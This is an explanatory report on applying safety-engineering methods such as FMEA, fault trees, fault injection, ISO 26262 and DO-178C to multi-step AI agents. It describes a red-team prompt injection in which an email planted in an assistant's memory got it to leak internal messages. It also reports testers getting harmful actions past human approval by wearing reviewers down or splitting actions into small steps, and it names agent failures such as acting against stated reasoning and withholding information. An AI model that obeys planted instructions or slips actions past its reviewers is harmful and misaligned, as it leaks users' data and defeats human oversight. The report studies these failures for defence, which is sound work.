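# Fault injection and failure mode analysis for multi-step AI agents

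## How engineers analyse failures, and what an agent pipeline is

Failure mode analysis and fault injection are ways to find out how a system can fail before it does so in service. In failure mode analysis, engineers list on paper how each part can fail and trace how each failure would affect the whole system. In fault injection, they deliberately break a part during a test and record whether the rest of the system can handle the failure. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, put the age of the paper methods at 50 to 60 years and noted that when the methods were developed, most engineered systems were mechanical and random hardware breakdowns were the main threat to safety.

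AI agents are a much newer kind of system. An agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, that works through a task in several steps and can act on other software. The model is connected to a retriever that fetches documents, tools that read or change outside systems, and checks on what the model tries to do. The model and these components together form an agent pipeline.

Two sets of rules show how engineers apply the older methods to safety. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and DO-178C is the guidance that aviation authorities accept for software on board aircraft. Both predate multi-step AI agents, and both rely on assumptions about parts and their failures that may not hold for an agent pipeline.

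### A refund agent

An online shop might let an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle has stopped working and asks for their money back. The pipeline then runs six steps.

1. The retriever searches the shop's policy documents and fetches the passages closest to the customer's message. One of them holds the rule that the shop refunds faulty goods up to 30 days after delivery.
2. The language model receives the message and the passages as text, and writes a call to a tool that reads orders.
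3. The tool returns the order: one kettle, €40, delivered 12 days ago.
4. The model compares the order with the policy and writes a second call, this time to the payment tool, for a refund of €40.
5. Before the payment tool runs, an approval check compares the amount with the price in the order record and looks for an earlier refund. The check is ordinary code with no model in it. It sends any refund above €200 to a member of staff.
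6. The payment tool moves the money and returns a confirmation, and the model writes back to the customer.

The pipeline can call the order-reading tool twice without harm, but if it calls the payment tool twice, the shop loses €40. Only the model handles the delivery date, and it does so as text, so a wrong date looks the same as a correct one.

### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though the words are near synonyms in ordinary speech. They mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

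Suppose the shop has shortened its refund period from 60 days to 30, but nobody has deleted the old policy document. The old document is a fault. It stays dormant until the retriever fetches it for a customer, which activates the fault and produces an error, the outdated 60-day limit in the model's input. The failure occurs when a customer whose order arrived 45 days ago gets a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The approval check does not prevent this because it covers only amounts.

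The same error doesn't change the outcome for the kettle, which was delivered 12 days ago, because the customer qualifies under either limit. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of a system. Judging an agent by its results alone misses these errors, because a run can end with the correct payment even if an intermediate step had the wrong policy.

The labels also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. When the retriever returns an outdated rule, the team that maintains the retriever already counts this as a failure, but for the pipeline as a whole it is an internal error that may or may not lead to a failure.

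Under the definition of failure, a service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification described the intended function badly. For example, if the shop's rule did not specify whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, the agent could follow the rule as written and still pay out money that the shop meant to keep.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

A failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts with a system's parts and works upwards to the whole. The team sets the boundary of the system and lists each component and its function. For each component, it lists the failure modes, which are the ways the component can fail to do its job. For each failure mode, it then records the effects on neighbouring parts and on the whole system, the likely causes, and anything that would detect or stop the failure.

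One row for the refund agent might cover the tool that reads orders. The failure mode is that the tool returns another customer's order. The local effect is that the model works from the wrong price and delivery date, and the system effect is a wrong refund or a wrong refusal. The detection entry is "none" because the reply is well formed and raises no alarm. A fault that gives no error signal is called a silent fault.

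Many teams then score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often the failure occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores, deal with the highest products first, and score again after the fix. The arithmetic is crude because a severe, rare failure with scores of 9, 2 and 5 gets the same product, 90, as a mild, frequent one with scores of 3, 6 and 5, though few engineers would treat the two alike.

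FMEA is weakest at handling combinations because it examines failures one at a time. Van Eikema Hommes calls it laborious to find all the combined failures that could endanger a complex system. It is even harder to foresee cases in which every part is working but the combination is dangerous.

### Fault trees

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst begins with one unwanted event, the top event, and asks what could cause it. Each answer becomes a branch. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. The analyst continues until the branches end in basic events that need no further explanation.

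*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016), a conference paper reprinted in the engineering magazine *In Compliance*, works through a warning-light circuit with two lamps. The top event is that no warning appears, which happens if a resistor breaks the circuit, a capacitor short-circuits, or both lamps burn out. The tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, with two basic events and an AND gate for the lamps beneath it.

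The analyst reads the minimal cut sets off the finished tree. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, define a cut set as a set of basic events that causes the top event, and call it minimal if no smaller set within it does the same. The lamp circuit has three minimal cut sets: the resistor alone, the capacitor alone, and the two lamps together. These are useful even without numbers, because a cut set with a single member shows where the design has no backup.

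With numbers, the tree yields a probability. For rare and independent events, the chance of the top event is close to the sum over the cut sets:

P(no warning) ≈ P(resistor) + P(capacitor) + P(X) × P(Y)

The failure rate in the article, calculated from component failure rates in a handbook, is about 5.06 failures per billion hours of operation. The chance of failure over the assumed lifetime of 9,500 hours is therefore roughly 5 in 100,000.

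If each lamp has a 1% chance of burning out, the formula puts the chance of losing both at 0.01%. That holds only if nothing can destroy both lamps together, and one voltage surge might. A more basic limit is that a fault tree contains only the causes its analysts thought of. Van Eikema Hommes describes typical fault trees as records of brainstorming or expert opinion, and In Compliance calls the analysis a structured record of the analyst's best understanding, not proof of safety.

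### Fault injection

Analysis on paper produces claims such as "the approval check would catch that", and fault injection tests them. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes a campaign of such tests using four sets: faults, activations, readouts and measures. *The Art of Fault Injection* (Benso and Di Carlo, 2011) bases its practical advice on the same four sets.

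Engineers first write a fault model, which states what kinds of fault they will inject, where and when. The number of possible experiments is the number of kinds times the number of places times the number of moments. This is usually far too many to run, so they take a sample. For the refund agent, one entry might be to make the delivery date 40 days later in the first reply from the order tool. A small program between the tool and the model can make that change without modifying either.

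Activations are the inputs that exercise the system during the test, here a collection of customer messages. They matter because some never trigger the injected fault. In a conversation about opening hours, for example, the model never calls the order tool, so the altered date never enters the pipeline. Arlat's team excluded such runs when measuring how well a system handles errors, because they contained no error to handle.

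Readouts are the tool calls, replies, approvals, payments and times that the engineers record. Recording has to stop at some point, and an outcome that has not appeared by then may appear later or never. If the pipeline retries a refund payment after an hour but the log covers only ten minutes, the refund will look as if it never went out. Arlat and colleagues studied Delta-4, a fault-tolerant computer architecture from a European research project, and also saw errors that the system appeared to tolerate without detecting them. Such a run is hard to interpret because an unobserved mechanism may have removed the error, or the fault may still be in the machine.

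Measures are the figures that engineers calculate from the readouts. The central one is coverage, the share of faults that the system handles properly. Calculating coverage requires a test oracle, a person or program that decides whether the system behaved correctly in each run. A computer crash is trivial to judge, but judging a politely worded refusal of a refund can require a person who knows the shop's policy.

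Coverage is the probability that the system handles a fault once the fault has occurred. Arlat and colleagues insist that engineers must combine it with the rate at which faults occur before they can judge the system. Suppose the pipeline handles 970 of 1,000 injected wrong dates, a coverage of 97%. If the real order tool returns a wrong date in one conversation out of 10,000, about three conversations in a million end in a wrong decision. If it returns a wrong date in one out of 100, about three in 10,000 do, even though coverage is still 97%.

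### ISO 26262

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) outlines the process in the car standard. Engineers first use a hazard analysis to identify dangerous events at the level of the vehicle. They turn these into safety goals, then into safety requirements for the system, and finally into requirements for its hardware and software. They then test each level of the design against the requirements that produced it.

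Every safety goal receives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive it from the severity of the possible injuries, the exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and the controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avert the harm). Only the worst rating on all three leads to ASIL D. The level below A is "QM", for quality management, where ordinary quality procedures suffice.

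The last two ratings can greatly lower the level assigned to a severe hazard. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of a car using adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance by radar, on a tightly curved motorway exit. The system may not slow the car enough to avoid hitting the one ahead. Severity is in the top class, but the scenario is rated only QM because drivers seldom have the system switched on in this situation and the standard's examples treat the loss of a driver aid as easy to control. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported that view of controllability. The hazard's final level may still be higher, because it must follow the hazard's worst scenario.

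The level determines how much analysis and testing the standard calls for. In Part 5, on hardware, ISO (2018) highly recommends an analysis from causes to effects, such as an FMEA, at all four levels, but an analysis from effects back to causes, such as a fault tree, only at levels C and D.

Part 5 also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. A technical note from a chipmaker, Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, lists them:

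| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Violations of the safety goal per hour | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

The first metric concerns faults that can violate a safety goal on their own. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on tools for safety arguments, gives the formula:

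single-point fault metric = 1 − Σ(λSPF + λRF) / Σλ

Here λ is a failure rate, and the sums run over the safety-related hardware. SPF stands for single-point faults, which no safety mechanism covers, and RF for residual faults, which an existing mechanism fails to catch. The latent-fault metric applies to the remaining faults and falls when many of them can go undetected until a second fault makes them dangerous.

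An In Compliance example applies the first metric to an electric power steering system. The chip that drives the motor fails at an estimated 28 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. A check on the motor current catches 90% of those failures, leaving 2.8 FIT of residual faults. Taken alone, the chip would score 90%, which is enough for ASIL B but well short of ASIL D. The hourly limit for ASIL D is 10 FIT, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) also reports.

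Manufacturers do not always have to use these figures. ISO lets them derive the target for the single-point metric from a similar, well-trusted design instead of the table, and Infineon notes that they may evaluate each cause of a violation separately instead of calculating the hourly rate.

The standard recommends methods for software, more strongly at higher levels, but sets no failure rate. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the standard's list of error-handling methods. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended method is graceful degradation, which prioritises the functions most important for safety. Independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended at ASIL D. Engineers must also measure how much of the code their tests exercise.

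The standard lists fault injection among the tests for the integrated system (Part 4), hardware (Part 5) and software (Part 6). For hardware designs, ISO mentions it as a way to check particular points that analysis alone cannot settle.

### DO-178C

In aviation, FMEA and fault trees belong to the system safety process, not to DO-178C, where people often look for them by mistake. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, ARP4761A covers the methods for assessing their safety, including FMEA and fault trees, and DO-178C covers the software component. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes the same division under the earlier editions, ARP4754A and ARP4761. DO-178C takes the software's safety requirements as given from the system level.

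The system process also assigns the software level. Level A applies where faulty software could contribute to a catastrophic failure of the aircraft, B to a hazardous one, C to a major one, and D to a minor one. Level E applies where safety is unaffected. The level depends only on severity, not on exposure or controllability, and Van Eikema Hommes regards this as the most conservative approach among the standards in that study.

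Testing under DO-178C starts from the requirements. For each requirement, engineers write tests with normal inputs and robustness tests with abnormal ones, such as values out of range. Robustness tests are DO-178C's closest equivalent to fault injection. Engineers then measure structural coverage, which is the parts of the code that these tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must reach every statement. At Level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a piece of code, that suggests a test or requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

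DO-178C sets no failure rate for software and does not accept reliability models as a substitute. According to Van Eikema Hommes, this is because nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they can for random hardware failures. Tables that list an hourly failure rate next to each software level can therefore mislead. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists Level A beside 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but that rate is a target for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, not a measure of the software.

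### Six assumptions

Later work has extended both standards towards machine learning. The methods make six assumptions that hold well enough for relays and brake controllers. They hold less well for agent pipelines, though how much less varies widely from one assumption to another.

1. Each part has a specification. Without one, nobody can say what counts as a failure, and a requirements-based test has nothing to start from. The payment tool in the refund agent has a specification. The model has, at best, a page of instructions in plain language, and no line of it settles what to do about a kettle that arrived 31 days ago during a postal strike.

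2. Engineers can list the ways in which a part fails. A resistor breaks the circuit, short-circuits or drifts from its value. A language model can write any text at all, so a list of its failure modes has to consist of broad categories, and people tend to draw those from incidents they have already seen. Van Eikema Hommes raises the same objection to brainstorming and checklists for any new technology.

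3. Failure rates are stable. ISO accepts rates from industry handbooks, from field returns with a confidence level of at least 70%, or from structured expert judgement, and all three presume that tomorrow's parts will fail much as yesterday's did. With software the rate also depends on the users. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore build the operational profile, a description of how people will use the software, into their estimates. A refund agent meets different customers after Christmas than in June, and its supplier may replace the model in between.

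4. Engineers know which failures depend on each other. Multiplying probabilities in a fault tree is legitimate only for independent events, and In Compliance cites evidence that analysts tend to believe in the independence of events they have drawn separately. In the refund agent, the model and the approval check both take the price from the order record, so one wrong record defeats both, a common-cause failure.

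5. Injected faults resemble real ones. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003) call this fault representativeness, the plausibility of the fault model with respect to actual faults. Benso and Di Carlo warn that a bad fault list invalidates an experiment completely, and admit that researchers, themselves included, have often made mistakes of method. One popular fault, the flipping of a single memory bit, owes part of its popularity to being the easiest to inject. For an agent, the easy choice is a tool that returns an error code. A plausible record that happens to be three weeks old takes more work to fake.

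6. A part behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. For a relay this hardly needs saying: given the same voltage and temperature, it switches on the test bench as it does in the car. A language model responds to text, and an order number such as "TEST-0001", or a customer called John Doe who buys forty kettles in a minute, is part of the text it receives.

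## How car and aircraft standards treat machine learning

Under both ISO 26262 and DO-178C, engineers are supposed to write down what a piece of software must do before anyone builds it. Machine learning developers largely skip that step. They collect examples, and a training program adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the outputs match the examples well enough. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) reviewed the ten parts of the car standard's 2011 edition and found that this approach causes trouble in two areas, hazard analysis and software development.

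### Specifying a pedestrian

It is easy to require that a car recognise pedestrians and avoid hitting them, but hard to refine that requirement into something a programmer could implement. Defining a pedestrian as "an upright figure on two legs" excludes wheelchair users and crouching children, while "any person outside a vehicle" doesn't specify what a person looks like in a grid of pixels. Salay and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that functions like this may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people grasp such categories partly through examples and no set of rules fully captures them. If so, banning machine learning would not help, since learning from examples may be the only way to build the function.

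In machine learning, the training set takes the place of the specification, which leaves the specification always incomplete. This undermines the standard's central procedure, because testers have no complete requirement to test against and assessors cannot trace a safety goal to a particular weight. A good fit to the training examples shows only that the training worked.

Engineers can still specify what the training data must contain and check that it does. They can also write partial rules. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets the system discard some false detections, such as a large figure on a billboard. The rule doesn't help when the model fails to detect a real pedestrian, such as a child.

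The software part of the standard also lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual units of software. About 40% of those 34 do not apply to a learned component because they concern the text of a program, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, colleagues go through a design together, but nobody can follow a neural network by reading its weights. The rest apply unchanged, including fault injection, which engineers can do by cutting links in the network or changing weights at random.

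Salay and colleagues also argue that failure analysis carries over to machine learning. Learned components have new kinds of fault, such as a bad training set or a badly designed reward. A car penalised for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance. They see no need for a new kind of analysis, because every such fault shows up as a wrong output for some input, as most software faults do. This is true but not much help to someone filling in an FMEA, because wrong outputs as different as failing to detect a child at dusk and braking hard for a litter bin need different safeguards.

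### Full coverage from one photograph

Structural coverage, the DO-178C check for untested code, works in ordinary software because different inputs run different branches of the code. The refund agent's approval check has one branch for amounts above €200 and another for the rest. If a tester tries only a refund for a €40 kettle, the coverage report shows that the branch for larger amounts never ran.

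The code of a simple neural network is mostly one short loop that, for each unit, multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. Processing a single photograph of an empty road runs every line of this loop, and it takes both branches because some sums are negative and others positive. The test therefore reaches 100% code coverage without checking whether the network can recognize a pedestrian. It would very probably reach 100% even if all the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, which would leave the network unable to tell a person from a lamp post.

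Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer also point out, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, that one test case can be enough for full code coverage of a model in aircraft software. Code coverage still works for the ordinary code around the model, but the model's behavior depends on its weights, which code coverage does not examine.

### Cars: harm without a fault

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 did not add a method for learned components. Other documents filled part of the gap, including ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with hazards that arise when all of a car's parts work as built. For example, a camera may work and its software may be free of bugs, yet the system may fail to recognise a pedestrian behind a large umbrella. Under ISO 26262 alone, it is hard to say what malfunctioned. ISO 21448 classes this as a functional insufficiency,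 meaning that either the specification did not cover the situation or the component cannot perform well enough in it.

In the standard's terms, the umbrella is a triggering condition, a feature of the scene that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the function may operate, and they search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. The search never proves that none are left; it is meant to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

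A failure analysis therefore has to list situations as well as component breakdowns, and the list of situations has no natural end. The refund agent has functional insufficiencies too. If the order record gives a delivery date as 03/04 and the model reads it as 4 March when the shop meant 3 April, every part has worked as built, but the customer may still get the wrong answer.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies both ideas to AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers first derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle. In the safety analysis, they must then identify how the system's outputs could violate those requirements and trace the possible causes, which helps them choose measures to prevent the errors or limit their effects. Causes can lie in the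 data, the model's design, its training, or the hardware and software that run it.

If a model outputs "no pedestrian" when someone is behind an umbrella, the training set may contain too few umbrellas, or the people who labelled the images may have skipped partly hidden figures. Developers could collect more pictures, correct the labels, or add a radar that does not depend on the camera. They would then test whether the change worked and use the result as evidence in an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough. FMEA and fault trees can still be used here, but their entries now include gaps in data sets as well as hardware faults such as broken wires.

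### Aviation: a second V

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance, in a concept paper on AI that it has expanded in stages. The second version, issued in 2024, covers Level 1 and Level 2 applications. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work in a team with them, and Level 3 covers advanced automation.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA's version adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In the added work, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers set requirements for the learned component, then collect and check separate data for training, validation and testing. They train the model and verify it on data it has not seen. Then, before testing the whole system, they transfer the model to the aircraft's hardware and check that it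 still behaves as it did on the computers used to train it. EASA calls the added discipline learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the model performs as required and handles new inputs.

The W-shaped process lets engineers trace a requirement to the data that represent it and to the training run that produced a particular version of the model, since they cannot trace it to individual weights. EASA also expects quantified limits on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Such limits are hard to establish for a large network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point to MLEAP, a research project that investigated practical ways to do so.

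ED-324/ARP6983 follows a similar W-shaped development process. EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards in Europe, is developing it with SAE International, a US engineering standards body. The standard groups one or more models and the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent", which engineers assess as a single unit. Ordinary standards still apply to the aircraft system above it and to the software and hardware below it.

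The target publication date for ARP6983 / ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation, gave a target of June 2026 and reported that an SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments by April 2025. The public consultation had just begun, and it was open until mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a later target, the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the responsible working group, still lists the document as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026.

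EASA has started turning guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, which refers to the ED-324 draft, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the comments. A further proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe that company's small neural network for recommending a cruising altitude. The network is classed as Level D, the lowest level for software that can affect safety, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable, including the conditions of use, the training data and the test results.

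The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that the draft focuses on how developers make a model and not enough on measuring the finished model. This is a strong objection for learned software. A careful process makes a good model more likely, but two training runs on the same data can produce different models, and only one of them will be installed on the aircraft.

### From a safety target to an error rate

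*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a performance target for the finished model in a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so the safety assessment rates a lost or faulty warning as minor and allows it up to once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree divides that allowance among the parts of the system. After an adjustment for the number of signs on a typical flight, the learned component must miss a sign in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

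The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore misses the sign when the model fails on 7 or more. If p is the chance of failing on one image, and the images are independent, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, which gives a chance of about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit.

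So a model that fails on one image in ten can meet a target of two missed signs in 10,000. The improvement comes almost entirely from assuming that failures on different images are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false. The images show the same sign from nearly the same place a moment apart, and low sun that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the model succeeds or fails on all 12 images together, the system misses 1,000 signs in 10,000, which is 500 times the limit.

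Pai proposes using the calculation only to set requirements. To verify them, engineers must test the finished component on realistic sequences of images, because a model can satisfy the per-image requirement and still miss far too many signs. Testing also takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that estimating the per-image error rate to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being further out, takes 26,393 independent images. Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a single miss.

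Assigning a failure probability to a learned model in a fault tree departs from aviation practice, which reserves such numbers for hardware. Pai justifies it by pointing out that a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, and that the randomness comes from which images it receives. The failure rate therefore describes the model together with its surroundings. If an airline starts flying to an airport with different lighting, the rate may change even if the model does not. Pai also leaves out false alarms and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

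### Whether the documents reach an agent

The documents differ in the kinds of learning they cover. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. In unsupervised learning, a model learns patterns from examples without answers, and in reinforcement learning, it receives rewards based on the results of its actions.

| Document | Techniques covered | Other limits | Status in December 2026 |
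|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | any technique | road vehicles | published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in general, with most detail on machine learning | road vehicles | published 2024 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | supervised learning, with the model fixed after training | aircraft and air traffic systems, up to software Level C or its equivalent | draft |
| EASA's first proposed rules | supervised and unsupervised learning | Levels 1 and 2 | proposal |
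| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules | adds Level 3 | draft |

None of them covers the refund agent, because it is not part of a car or an aircraft. An agent that helped to run a flight would be a closer fit, but it would still fall outside the first issue of ED-324, which does not cover reinforcement learning. Developers of language models commonly use that technique after the initial training on text, even if the agent's weights may then stay fixed in service, as the draft requires. A second issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, according to SAE International & EUROCAE, and a EUROCAE report on the gaps in that area is due in June 2027. EASA's proposed rules leave generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens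 consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's concept paper is moving faster. The agency put Proposed Issue 03 out for comment in June 2026, and Ryan quotes EASA's remark that the new applications include operations where the human user is "not present".

ISO/PAS 8800 could apply to a language model with a safety-related job in a car, but that would not settle how to analyse the model. Pai's calculation works because the sign detector has one task and always receives 12 images. An agent may take four steps on one job and forty on the next, and what it reads at each step depends on what it did before. Salay and colleagues advised against "end-to-end" learning, in which one model replaces the whole chain from sensor to steering, because engineers then lose the stable set of components that the standard expects them to analyse. An agent that plans its own work presents a similar problem because its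 tools stay the same, but it chooses the order in which to use them only during the run.

The W-shaped process is also hard to apply to a rented language model because it relies on records of the training data and of each training run, which the company renting the model usually doesn't have. The evidence that company can gather comes mostly from tests of the finished system, which is the kind the FAA prefers.

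One of Salay and colleagues' recommendations, a "safety envelope", needs no such records. The envelope is a set of actions known to be safe, and the learned component has to choose from it. The refund agent's approval check partly limits the agent's actions in this way. The check is ordinary code, so engineers can specify it completely and test every branch, regardless of what the model was trained on.

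## Failure mode and effects analysis of AI agents

An FMEA is only as good as its list of failure modes. A programmer could quickly list those of the refund agent's approval check, which can pass a wrong amount, block a correct one, or fail to run. Nobody has a complete list for the language model. Microsoft based its list on the work of its security testers, researchers at Berkeley used records of agents at work, and a Canadian group used bug reports. The three lists overlap less than one might expect.

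### Microsoft's list

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI products to find their weaknesses, published its list of agent failure modes in April 2025 as *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe it as a failure mode and effects analysis of agent systems, including kinds of systems that developers had only planned. According to Microsoft, the team started from failures it had found in the company's own agents, asked other Microsoft groups to vet them, and interviewed outside developers.

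The taxonomy has 27 entries. It distinguishes security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that only agents can have from failures already known in other generative AI, which matter more once a model can act.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 4 entries, such as an agent that puts its task ahead of people's safety | 6 entries, such as a malicious agent that an attacker adds to a team |
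| Already known | 7 entries, such as invented facts and misread instructions | 10 entries, such as false memories that an attacker plants |

"Safety" is broader here than in ISO 26262 and includes an agent that schedules meetings to suit American staff at everyone else's expense. But 16 of the 27 entries are security failures, and most of those involve an attacker. The refund agent's old policy document doesn't fit this list well. The closest entry is knowledge base poisoning, in which someone plants false text, whereas the old policy was a file that nobody remembered to delete. The customer would get the same wrong refund either way, but tighter access rights would prevent only the poisoning.

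Each entry in the taxonomy has a description, its possible impact and effects, the kinds of system at risk and a sample scenario. The entries have no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. The effects column doesn't help to rank them either, because all six of the new security failures have the same six possible effects, from user harm to denial of service. A team can use the taxonomy as a checklist of possible failures, but it will have to decide what to fix first.

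The white paper contains one measured example, an email assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that stores facts from the emails it reads and can look them up later. The red team sent it an ordinary-looking email containing an instruction to pass certain internal messages to an outsider, and the assistant stored the instruction in its memory. It then leaked four of ten later emails on the relevant subject. In the other six cases, it hadn't checked its memory before replying.

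The team then told the assistant to check its memory before answering any email, and the share of leaked messages rose above 80%. The sample was only ten emails, but the explanation is convincing because the team could see whether the assistant had consulted its memory. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a general performance test would not have revealed the problem.

"The assistant does not check its memory" is a valid failure mode, but the obvious fix is the instruction that doubled the attack's success. An FMEA form has no column for how a fix in one row affects the other rows, so rescoring after a fix helps only if the team rescores the whole sheet, not just the row it has been working on.

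Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) added seven categories of failure after a year of tests on agents in use. The tests confirmed some of the original predictions and contradicted others. Several of the new categories reflect changes in the technology. One covers abuse of plug-ins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents call tools. Another covers agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen.

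Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps so small that none seemed worth reviewing. An analyst who gave each step its own row in the FMEA table would rate every row as minor and miss the combined harm of the steps.

### Failure modes from records of agents at work

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes based on 150 traces, which are step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. The traces came from five systems in which several agents share a programming or mathematics task. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the traces and labelling what went wrong, and stopped when further traces produced no new kinds of failure.

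| Category | Failure modes and their share of the failures found |
|---|---|
| System design | repeating a step (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), departing from the agent's role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
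| Verification | checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages come from 1,642 traces, most of them labelled only by a language model. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Three human annotators reached 0.88 among themselves, but only after several rounds of discussing disagreements and rewriting the definitions. On systems that were not used to write the definitions, human agreement was 0.79, which is probably the better estimate for a team using MAST for the first time.

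The percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they add up to 100%. They can't be used as occurrence scores in an FMEA, because an occurrence score is based on the chance of a failure in a run.

A failure mode's frequency is also a poor guide to its severity. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations and compares successful runs with failed ones. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps, the most frequent failure mode in MAST, were common in both groups, at 71% and 59%, which suggests that they are often harmless. In the refund agent, however, a repeated payment would be harmful.

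Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from the system's design, not the model. They tested this on ChatDev, a group of agents that play roles in a software company. When they added a check of the finished program against the original task, the success rate rose by 15.6% with the same model. This result gives their argument some support, but success rates stayed low. They mostly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the percentages in the table describe an earlier generation of agents.

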